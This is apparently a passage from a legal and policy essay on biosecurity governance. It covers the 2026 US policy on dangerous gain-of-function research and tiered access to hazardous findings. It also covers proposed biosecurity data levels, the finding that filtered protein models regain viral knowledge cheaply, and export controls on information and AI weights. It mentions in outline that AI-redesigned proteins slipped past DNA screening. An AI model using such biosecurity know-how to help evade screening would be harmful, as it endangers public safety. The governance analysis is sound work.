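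The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. What has changed is the range of organisms. In the text that ASPR publishes, a biological agent is any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal, a plant or any "other living organism", or that can spoil food, water or equipment. Toxins from living things count too. Research on any of these falls under the ban if it meets two tests:

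- It seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one.
- It could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss to agriculture.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. One advantage is that the definition can cover organisms that do not exist yet. A footnote extends the definition to "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them and that nothing in nature would keep them in check, while others think it is too early for a ban.

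The policy also has a second tier, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes. The standard is whether experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. Researchers must first write a plan that changes the experiment so that it does not fall under the ban. Agencies can fund the research once a review body has confirmed that it does not.

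The drafting is hard to follow here. According to one definition, the plan is not a way to allow potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but the policy's table permits that research after review. The introduction says nobody should ever do the forbidden research, because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Yet a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefit of new vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A sympathetic reviewer could therefore decide that an experiment is useful enough to fall outside the forbidden category, while a cautious one could refuse to consider its usefulness.

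Foreign research comes under separate rules. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. This ban depends on who does the work and where, so it covers harmless as well as dangerous biology. As written, it does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works in an American laboratory. Before funding work in other countries, agencies must judge whether the laboratory's oversight meets American standards.

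### Attestations, the review body and penalties

Every lead scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must now attest in writing whether the proposal involves dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The university checks and certifies the answer. If the scientist answers that it might, a university committee of at least five experts helps prepare an assessment of the risks and benefits. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

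Researchers must keep checking whether their work meets the definition of forbidden research. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet it, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency and their university within 24 hours.

The strongest legal threat comes from the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. It allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false statement that is material to a payment. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. The 2026 policy makes every recipient agree that compliance is material, which removes one defence in advance, or at least weakens it. (The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's own label is relevant evidence on this question but does not settle it.)

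An honest misjudgement should not count as a knowing falsehood. But under a separate provision of the policy, a scientist who fails "to recognize and report" unanticipated results of the forbidden kind may lose existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The institution can face the same penalty for one employee's violation. A large medical school could therefore lose far more money than the research in question ever brought in.

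A single Independent Third-Party Review Body is meant to address the long-standing complaint that funders judged their own projects. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer grade their own homework. The review body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names. The body should normally give its advice within 90 days and must report publicly on its recommendations once a year. In an emergency, or when research is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a review within 30 days, but the policy doesn't explicitly allow them to skip it.

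Calling the body "independent" somewhat overstates its separation from the funding agencies, which set it up, decide which proposals are serious candidates for funding, and make the final decision after hearing its advice. The agencies can also refer a proposal whose author declared it harmless, but if neither the author nor the agency sees a problem, only the random audit is likely to find one. This improves on P3CO, which had no comparable audit. A regulator separate from the funding agencies would probably need an act of Congress. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk research.

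### Implementation so far

The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Depending on whether one counts from the date on the document or from its release, the first deadline fell on 18 or 26 October 2026 and the second on 17 or 25 November. (The policy's introduction allows 180 days for guidance, which would run into January 2027.)

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, required all projects that NIH had flagged to stay on hold until NIH set its own requirements. By early December, the agencies had apparently not announced the review body's members or NIH's requirements, and there was no sign that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 had resumed. NIH had moved faster on the companion policy for synthetic DNA. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* records an implementation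 notice for that policy on 13 November.

NIH is also revising its ordinary laboratory safety rules, which have applied mainly to genetically engineered material for nearly 50 years. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. This would address accidents like those in 2014 more directly than the July policy does, since none of them involved an experiment that the policy forbids.

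### Where the policy avoids speech, and where it comes close

The funding ban generally does not apply to purely computational research. A scientist may use federal money to model how a virus spreads, write software, or design a new pathogen on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects.

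Restricting laboratory work but not computational design helps avoid regulating speech, because a design is information. It also leaves a security risk, since a federally funded researcher could publish the design of a dangerous virus and someone with private money could try to build it. The current policy relies on DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work to stop that person. Critics of the 2024 policy had asked for rules on computational tools before the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

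Journals remain free to publish what they like. The policy suggests that they "should consider" procedures for reviewing papers on potentially dangerous research, and that editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took.

Other passages come closer to controlling publication. The list of harmful consequences can include an "information hazard", which the policy does not define but which usually means a risk from spreading true information. The modified mousepox virus could not infect people, but under the 2026 definition similar research could be ineligible for federal money solely because of concern that readers might apply the method to smallpox.

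Refusing to fund such an experiment is still very different from suppressing a paper about it. The risk-reduction plans are more troublesome because they become conditions of the grant. They can include restrictions on transferring technology, notice to journal publishers before researchers submit a manuscript, and "other information sharing management". Universities must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research.

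An agency could read these words as a request for a conversation with the editor, or as a power to withhold a methods section. The 2012 policy was more explicit about the options, naming voluntary redaction and classification under President Reagan's 1985 directive, which the 2026 text does not mention. If an agency used a plan to require approval before publication, it would face the same doubts that Kraemer and Gostin raised about unconstitutional grant conditions.

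### Four experiments under four definitions

The difference between a list and a set of outcomes is clearest in particular experiments. The table treats each experiment as if its researchers had applied for a federal grant.

| Experiment | 2012 DURC policy | 2017 P3CO review | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 made to spread between ferrets | Covered, but fundable with safeguards | Covered; HHS panel reviews it | Category 2; department reviews it | Forbidden |
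| Reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus | Covered; the virus is on the list | Doubtful, because it copies a natural virus and does not enhance one | Category 2; extinct pathogens expressly included | Forbidden |
| Boston University's hybrid coronavirus | Not covered; not on the list | Arguable | Probably Category 2 | At least needs independent review; perhaps forbidden |
| AI-designed virus that infects only bacteria | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Within the definition of an agent, but allowed if it poses no serious danger to society |

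The first two rows show that experiments the US government once funded, and would have continued to fund after review, are now prohibited in every federally funded laboratory.

The Boston case is the hardest. In 2022, researchers there put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which helps the variant evade immunity, onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the unusually vulnerable mice infected with it, compared with none of those infected with Omicron and all of those infected with the original strain. The university said the work was not gain-of-function research because the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. Critics said it was, because the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron. They also worried about a virus that combined Omicron's ability to evade immunity with greater severity.

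Both comparisons were accurate. A rule against making an agent more harmful needs to specify the starting point, and the 2026 policy does not. It does list disrupting immunity as a separate outcome, which makes the Boston experiment easier to classify than it was under P3CO. But reviewers would still have to decide whether an escape could have had serious consequences in a population with widespread immunity to both parent viruses. The university said that NIH had not funded the experiment directly, but NIH said it should have been told about it beforehand.

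The bacterial virus comes from a 2025 project at the Arc Institute and Stanford University. Researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*. They made and tested about 300, of which 16 worked. A mixture of the working viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics cannot treat.

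Bacteria are living organisms, so a virus that kills them meets the 2026 definition of a biological agent, and one that infects resistant bacteria arguably has an altered host range. Although this project is not dangerous gain-of-function research in the ordinary sense, it escapes the ban only because it is hard to see how it could harm society. The researchers would have to make that judgement and sign for it before building the viruses with federal money. The design stage is exempt.

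Under the 2012 list, most biologists could ignore the policy. Now anyone who modifies a microbe has to consider it, and nearly every case depends on the vague test of social consequences. Combining a list with the outcome test would probably work better. Agencies could publish a list of organisms and routine techniques that they presume to be safe, keep the outcome test for everything else, and update the list as they decide cases. The coming guidance could do this without a change to the policy.

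### Critics who want less, and critics who want more

Lipsitch has spent years asking for stricter controls, but he is still uneasy about the new ones. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy was meant to chill infectious disease research in general. She points out that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they need to run it. Her objection is strongest where the policy penalises people for failing to recognise a danger, since the safest response for researchers is to avoid any project that might need closer review. The 2025 suspensions make this fear reasonable.

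The American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

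P3CO's record is a fair answer to Doran. The preparedness argument is harder to judge because it covers different kinds of work. Experiments that make bird flu spread between mammals have so far helped surveillance only modestly, so the loss from stopping them may also be modest. The loss to drug development could be greater. Companies and academic laboratories routinely grow viruses in the presence of a new antiviral to see whether they become resistant, and regulators expect the results before human trials. Creating a resistant virus is one of the seven outcomes. The policy includes a promise not to prohibit essential vaccines and treatments, but no explicit exemption for these tests.

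People who want tighter control mostly object that funding rules cannot cover all dangerous research. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in its privately funded projects and report it every year. The policy encourages the university to stop that research but does not require it to. A company with no federal money does not have to report anything, though ignoring the policy's standards may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. OSTP concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

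The specialists the Harvard school cited in 2024 wanted Congress to apply that year's review rules to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever funded it. The 2026 definition would be a poor basis for such a law. Researchers who misread a grant condition lose money, but under a criminal statute with the same wording they could go to prison for misjudging what counts as a significant consequence for society. Congress would need a narrower rule, such as requiring a licence for a short list of experiments on viruses that can already cause pandemics, and it would have to decide who should give private laboratories permission.

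## Sharing dangerous findings with vetted readers only

Even a strict limit on experiments leaves some findings that many scientists need but a few readers might misuse. *Tiered access* means giving such material only to vetted people, with more vetting for more dangerous material. It combines a publication control with a person control, because the authors leave the detail out of the paper but colleagues who qualify can still get it.

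Redaction alone keeps the detail from everyone outside the original team. Under classification, the state decides who gets it, and a cleared person who leaks it can go to prison. A journal, university or charity can run tiered access without a government order. HHS promised such a channel for the H5N1 papers but never opened one, so in effect it was asking the journals for plain redaction.

Medical researchers already share patients' data this way. To download individual records from the restricted studies in ImmPort, an immunology archive, scientists must prove who they are, get approval for what they intend to do and sign a data use agreement.

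A scheme for sharing dangerous biological material needs a custodian to hold it, preferably one that does not compete with the applicants. The custodian needs published criteria for who qualifies, and rules on whether recipients may copy the material, show it to students or publish work based on it. Applicants need a deadline for an answer and somewhere to appeal. Funding has to last as long as the restriction, which may be much longer than a research grant. The restriction should end on a set date or after a specified event, because otherwise nobody has much reason to reconsider it.

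### The botulinum sequence

The botulinum case of 2013, in which researchers withheld a toxin's genetic sequence, had few of these features. The researchers, from the California Department of Public Health, had found the bacterium that produced it in a baby with botulism. A commentary in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, which published the work, said a government committee had approved the papers. Korch (2014) denied this on behalf of HHS in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. According to Korch, officials had spoken to one of the scientists but had not seen the manuscripts and had no authority to approve them. Nor had they recommended withholding the sequence, which the authors and editors had decided to do themselves.

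Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 paper had been through a similar dispute, asked why the team didn't wait until then to publish. The editors thought other scientists should hear about the toxin promptly.

Some of those scientists were unimpressed, including Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) complained that the authors had left out critical data and argued that the toxin looked like a hybrid of two known types.

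Meanwhile, federally vetted laboratories could get the bacterium itself under the select agent rules and could then sequence it. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration did so, and they put the genome in a public database 14 months after the original papers (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014, *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*). By then they knew that early CDC tests of an antitoxin had gone well. In June 2015, CIDRAP reported the full results, which confirmed that the toxin was a hybrid and showed that a recently licensed antitoxin completely blocked it in mice. Susan Maslanka, who led the tests, guessed that the California group had used an older and weaker military product.

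So the journal may have been waiting for an antitoxin that already existed. The original alarm had some basis, though, because existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins, according to a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*. The California scientists published a complete genome themselves in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021), which still called the toxin type H.

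Paul Keim had said during the H5N1 dispute that arranging distribution was not the NSABB's job, but he now proposed a way to do it. He praised the authors' caution but thought they could have sent the sequence confidentially to other laboratories under the kind of agreement scientists use to share samples. To stop anyone from using secrecy against competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that a sunset clause require its eventual release.

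### AI-redesigned proteins and an outside custodian

Ten years later, a Microsoft-led team set up something close to what Keim had described. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening. The team used freely available software. They worked entirely on computers, so the results do not show that the redesigned proteins would do any harm.

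The researchers kept the weakness confidential until a fix was ready, as a software company does with a security flaw. For ten months they worked privately with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and officials to update the screening tools. The updates greatly improved detection, but the tools still did not catch everything. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the updates.

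Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that the team consulted people about what to do with the data and code. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, and some urged restraint. The team placed the sensitive material with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and divided it into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to working software. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, an expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

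According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access. The scheme has almost everything the botulinum case lacked, although Microsoft does not mention an appeal for applicants the committee rejects.

Restricting access was also easier here than it would have been for the H5N1 papers. The people who most urgently needed the details were a fairly small group of screening specialists, many of whom were already involved. A repair was available, so the details were already somewhat less useful to an attacker, and a very rich company was willing to pay. Nobody could issue an update that protected people from Fouchier's virus, and the health officials who might have used his results worked in dozens of countries. The scheme is a good precedent for disclosing flaws in a defence, but weaker evidence that the approach would work for findings about pathogens.

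### Grading new data by risk

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of the data that link changes in a virus to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. This would make tiered access routine for those data. Some AI models learn from biological measurements much as a chatbot learns from text, and experts worry most about this kind of data because a model trained on it might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

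Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, explained to Fordham Now why they would regulate data and not the models. Building a specialised model is becoming cheap enough for many people to do, whereas the measurements come from laboratories and take money and skill to produce. A companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

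| Level | New data it would cover | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Users whose downloads the host records and limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
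| BDL-3 | Spread, severity, and resistance to immunity or drugs, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with an approved project, in a secure system |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural strain, in families that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance, in a secure system |

The secure systems were developed to protect genetic and medical privacy. In a *trusted research environment*, approved scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers analyse health records this way. Few such systems can handle the training of a large AI model, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can share.

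The proposal includes an appeals process because of NIH's experience with human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals, and decisions are difficult or impossible to challenge. Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write objective rules that name particular virus families and types of data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a local committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and a separate body would hear appeals.

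Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed this framework. According to the abstract in *Science*, they instead endorsed an earlier, more general appeal to keep biological AI from being used for weapons, which called for some system of data access control.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the "vast majority" of biological data would stay at BDL-0, but they don't give a percentage. For a rough sense of scale, a separate study found that proteins from viruses that infect humans make up about 0.11% of the entries in a large public protein database, while all viral proteins, together with closely related proteins from other organisms, make up 4.8%. The share that would fit BDL-1 lies between those two figures. The actual total would depend on future experiments, because the proposal doesn't cover existing data.

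Even so, BDL-1 is less "narrow" than the top levels. As written, it would cover a newly sequenced tomato virus or a routine sample of seasonal flu. The restrictions at that level are light, but they would apply to many people whose work raises no concern. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, made a similar complaint about NIH's draft rules on controlled access to research data, objecting that NIH had based them on national security standards and applied them to all data types alike.

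The legal difficulty is greater. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind every scientist, including those with private funding. This would close the main gap in the funding rules, but it would also forbid a privately funded scientist to post her own results without permission. A court that treated the data as speech would probably see the rules as a licensing system like Maryland's film board. Deadlines and appeals would help, but *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court, and an appeal to a tribunal does not meet that requirement. Microsoft avoided the problem because its researchers chose to restrict their own data.

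### Removing viral data from AI models

Some developers have left viral data out of their models' training without waiting for rules. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the openly released version of the model, which learns from proteins. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the DNA data used to train that model. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the data-level proposal, told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data matter, so they have to guess.

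The removal may not last, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), using models with up to three billion weights. Some of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, and two had also worked on the data-level proposal. The team trained some models on all the proteins and others with viral proteins removed, then compared the models' predictions.

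Removing the data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $100 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The $100 figure also excludes the work of finding the data, though most of the relevant sequences are already public.

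These tests measured how well the models predicted features of proteins, which falls well short of being able to cause harm. The team trained only one kind of model, once for each combination of model size and training data, and much of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Within those limits, the study suggests that leaving out data does little to stop a determined person who can get the same data elsewhere.

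The filtered models did not work out the missing virus families from the others, so they depended on data that someone could in principle withhold. This also somewhat supports the case for data controls. It is too late to withhold sequences, so the proposal depends on restricting laboratory measurements, which are scarcer. But Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models get much better at this, restricting new measurements will protect less than they hope.

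### Who gets in, and what gets out

Any committee that vets readers will find it easiest to approve people from famous universities, because these have security offices, recognisable email addresses and staff to fill in the forms. A good scientist at a small institute abroad may have none of these. A shared computing system would reduce the cost to poorer laboratories, but committees would still favour famous universities. Custodians could accept references from local health authorities. They could also publish their refusal rates by country, which would at least expose the problem.

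Scientists also have to want to take part. An academic at the University of Virginia, writing in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), notes that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward researchers for releasing software openly. He doubts they will give the same credit for restricted release, which also requires a laboratory to pay to host a service for years. He is writing about AI tools, but his concern applies equally to data.

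*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a harder problem. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Vaccine developers were using these results before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognise the outbreak before anyone knew how large it would become. An automatic exception would be safer: data on any new virus found spreading among people would stay open unless the panel decided otherwise.

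Other people may also rediscover what a custodian withholds. The botulinum sequence stayed secret for little more than a year, and anyone with enough skill could repeat Microsoft's work with the same public software. But a delay can be useful if someone acts during it. Microsoft's partners used the time to fix the screening tools, whereas the California group's secrecy mostly held up people who might have tested an antitoxin. Measurements that take a specialised laboratory months to produce should take others longer to reproduce than a sequence that any laboratory with a sample can read.

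Johnson's complaint about missing data applies fully to redaction. Tiered access resolves most of it if the custodian accepts checking a published claim as a sufficient reason for access and admits critics as readily as collaborators, but the wider public still has to trust the people given access.

Hidden markers in a dataset may reveal who copied it, and decoy records may expose an intruder, but no scheme can undo a leak. Keeping data inside a secure system protects it better than a signed promise does, because most users never hold a copy. But exporting a model trained inside the system may release much of what it learned from the data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

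## Treating information as an export

Export law covers some information, so a custodian who sends restricted data to a vetted scientist abroad may need a government licence as well as a signed agreement. Governments created export controls to keep weapons and sensitive equipment from hostile countries, and later extended the controls to knowledge of how to make such things. The same rules can now apply to a vial of virus, the protocol for producing it and a conversation with a foreign colleague about the protocol.

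In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers stricter rules for military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

### Controlled in private, free once published

In the Commerce rules, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the rules cover. These items include Nipah virus, the 1918 flu virus and the toxin ricin, so a company's unpublished method for producing any of them is controlled technology, as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. Whether a company needs a licence to send it depends on the destination. Commerce requires no licence to send some biological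 technologies to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. Breaking the licensing rules is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an essay by a lawyer who wants Commerce to use these powers more.

Revealing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as a shipment to the country where the foreign national most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to disclosures to American citizens or permanent residents. The laboratory head who explained a protocol to a visiting researcher over lunch would have needed a licence only if the virus was on Commerce's list, the visitor came from a country that the licensing rule covers, and no exclusion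 applied.

An exclusion usually does apply to academics. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified information stops being controlled technology when someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a journal's editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, if the author intends to publish it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* adds university courses, patents and fundamental research, which it defines much as President Reagan's 1985 directive did. Researchers lose the exclusion for fundamental research, as the H5N1 teams did, if they agree to limit who sees the results.

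These exclusions free only information and software. A laboratory that publishes a virus's genome may still need a licence to post the virus.

A company that wants to email its method for producing ricin to an engineer in a country outside the Australia Group will probably need a licence. Oddly, the exclusion does not require the company to ask before putting the method on a public website, where the engineer and everyone else can read it, and once posted, the method is no longer controlled technology. The exclusion makes some sense, because a licence cannot keep secret what anyone can look up, and a licence to publish would be a prior restraint. But the first reason applies only after the method is public, so it does not justify letting the company post it.

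Commerce has made two exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, a remnant of disputes that reached the courts in the 1990s. It also controls files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The firearm exception is the closer precedent for AI models because it applies specifically to files that a machine can use with little further human skill.

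### The Dutch licence for Fouchier's paper

When the NSABB reversed itself on the H5N1 papers in March 2012, Fouchier still could not send his revised manuscript to *Science*. The American controversy had surprised the Dutch government, according to slides from a 2015 Geneva meeting published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The government saw an export licence as its only instrument.

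A 2009 European Union regulation listed highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them, and it counted an email sent outside the EU as an export. Enemark (2017) recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* that no European government had used it to require a permit before a scientist submitted a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for exporting without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

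GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports an email in which Fouchier explained why the Dutch government insisted on acting before he submitted the revised manuscript. Once the journal formally had the manuscript, it would have a First Amendment right to publish, and Dutch officials had no power over an American editor. Export law had also already influenced the American decision. Imperiale, the NSABB member, said officials cited "legal and security impediments" when they told the board that a limited channel was impossible.

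On 23 April the Dutch government met privately with scientists and security experts in The Hague. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and the minister, Henk Bleker, granted it without conditions on 27 April. The licence requirement delayed the paper by a few weeks at most, but Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, still objected in principle to the requirement. The government rejected the objection in December, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem.

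The EU regulation exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", which it defined as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. The doctoral thesis *Interferences between non-proliferation and science* (Charatsis, 2016) describes how each side applied these exemptions. Fouchier argued that his team wanted to understand the genetics of airborne spread, that scientists had published the methods for modifying flu viruses since 2000, and that the mutations were known from earlier pandemics. The ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical goals even if the overall purpose was fundamental, and that familiar methods could still produce new and dangerous results.

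The court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. The judges read the regulation's exceptions narrowly because it existed to prevent the spread of weapons. In their view, making H5N1 spread through the air was a practical goal, and researchers could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic. They also found that Fouchier's team had made choices that led to entirely new results, and they took *Science*'s willingness to publish as a sign of novelty. The judges accepted that licensing could delay research and limit access to it, but gave higher priority to preventing proliferation.

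Journals want new results, and on the court's view a new result is not yet in the public domain, so the exception could hardly ever cover an original paper before publication. The present American rule avoids this by treating a manuscript as published once its author submits it intending to make it public. The court's idea of a practical goal is also very broad, since most experiments try to make something happen. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. In an interview with Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on the national biosecurity code of conduct, pointed out that Fouchier sometimes described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

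Fouchier had also complained that no other EU country would have demanded a licence, but the judges dismissed this as hypothetical. He may well have been right. Charatsis cites a 2011 European Commission survey, answered by 21 member states, in which only a few had ever received an application to export technology in intangible form and about half had no experience enforcing such controls.

CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now need a permit too. The Haarlem judgment behind that requirement stood for less than two years. In June 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled it and dismissed Fouchier's appeal, without deciding whether his research was basic. He had received an unconditional licence and suffered no damage beyond legal fees, so the court found that he had nothing left to gain from the case. It said the government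 should not have considered the objection and the lower court should not have heard the case.

The courts did not settle the main question of whether the government could demand the licence at all. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed the old rules still applied, and that a researcher would have to sue before applying for a licence to challenge them. Few scientists would delay a paper for several years to do that. He thought an author who published in a Dutch journal should formally need no licence, but the article would be online worldwide within minutes, and as far as he knew neither court had dealt with that. Conference talks raised the same problem. Fouchier had stopped discussing the disputed details in public, but only after his talk in Malta. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 and kept both exceptions.

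Enemark mainly objects that the Dutch government could only allow full publication or forbid it. He proposes a permit for targeted export. The government would let the journal's reviewers check the science, and if it then judged publication too risky, it would license the researchers to send the full paper to a list of named people abroad. Fouchier had estimated that about 1,000 experts could use his results. This is tiered access with a legal basis, and it would have helped in 2012. But the final step in Enemark's plan is to send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the plan might keep a method from terrorists but would give it to the governments that export controls are largely meant to stop.

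### The weights rule of January 2025

American officials first tried to put AI models on the export control list in the last days of the Biden administration. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a January 2025 rule that classified the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as controlled technology. Sending the weights anywhere would require a licence, although companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could send them to most destinations without one if the recipient stored them securely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for China, Russia and other countries of concern.

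The rule exempted any model whose weights had been published. It also exempted every closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the controls would have covered fewer models each time someone published a stronger one. If a Chinese company had released the most capable open weights, American companies could have exported any weaker closed model without a licence. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid restricting what rivals can already download. But it also meant that a developer had to deal with BIS only if it kept its weights secret.

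Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

### The directive of June 2026

Thirteen months later the same administration went further than the rule it had dropped. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

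Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

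Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that those services might use them. But the regulation concerns only a handful of countries, so it is weak support for a ban that included Canadians and Britons.

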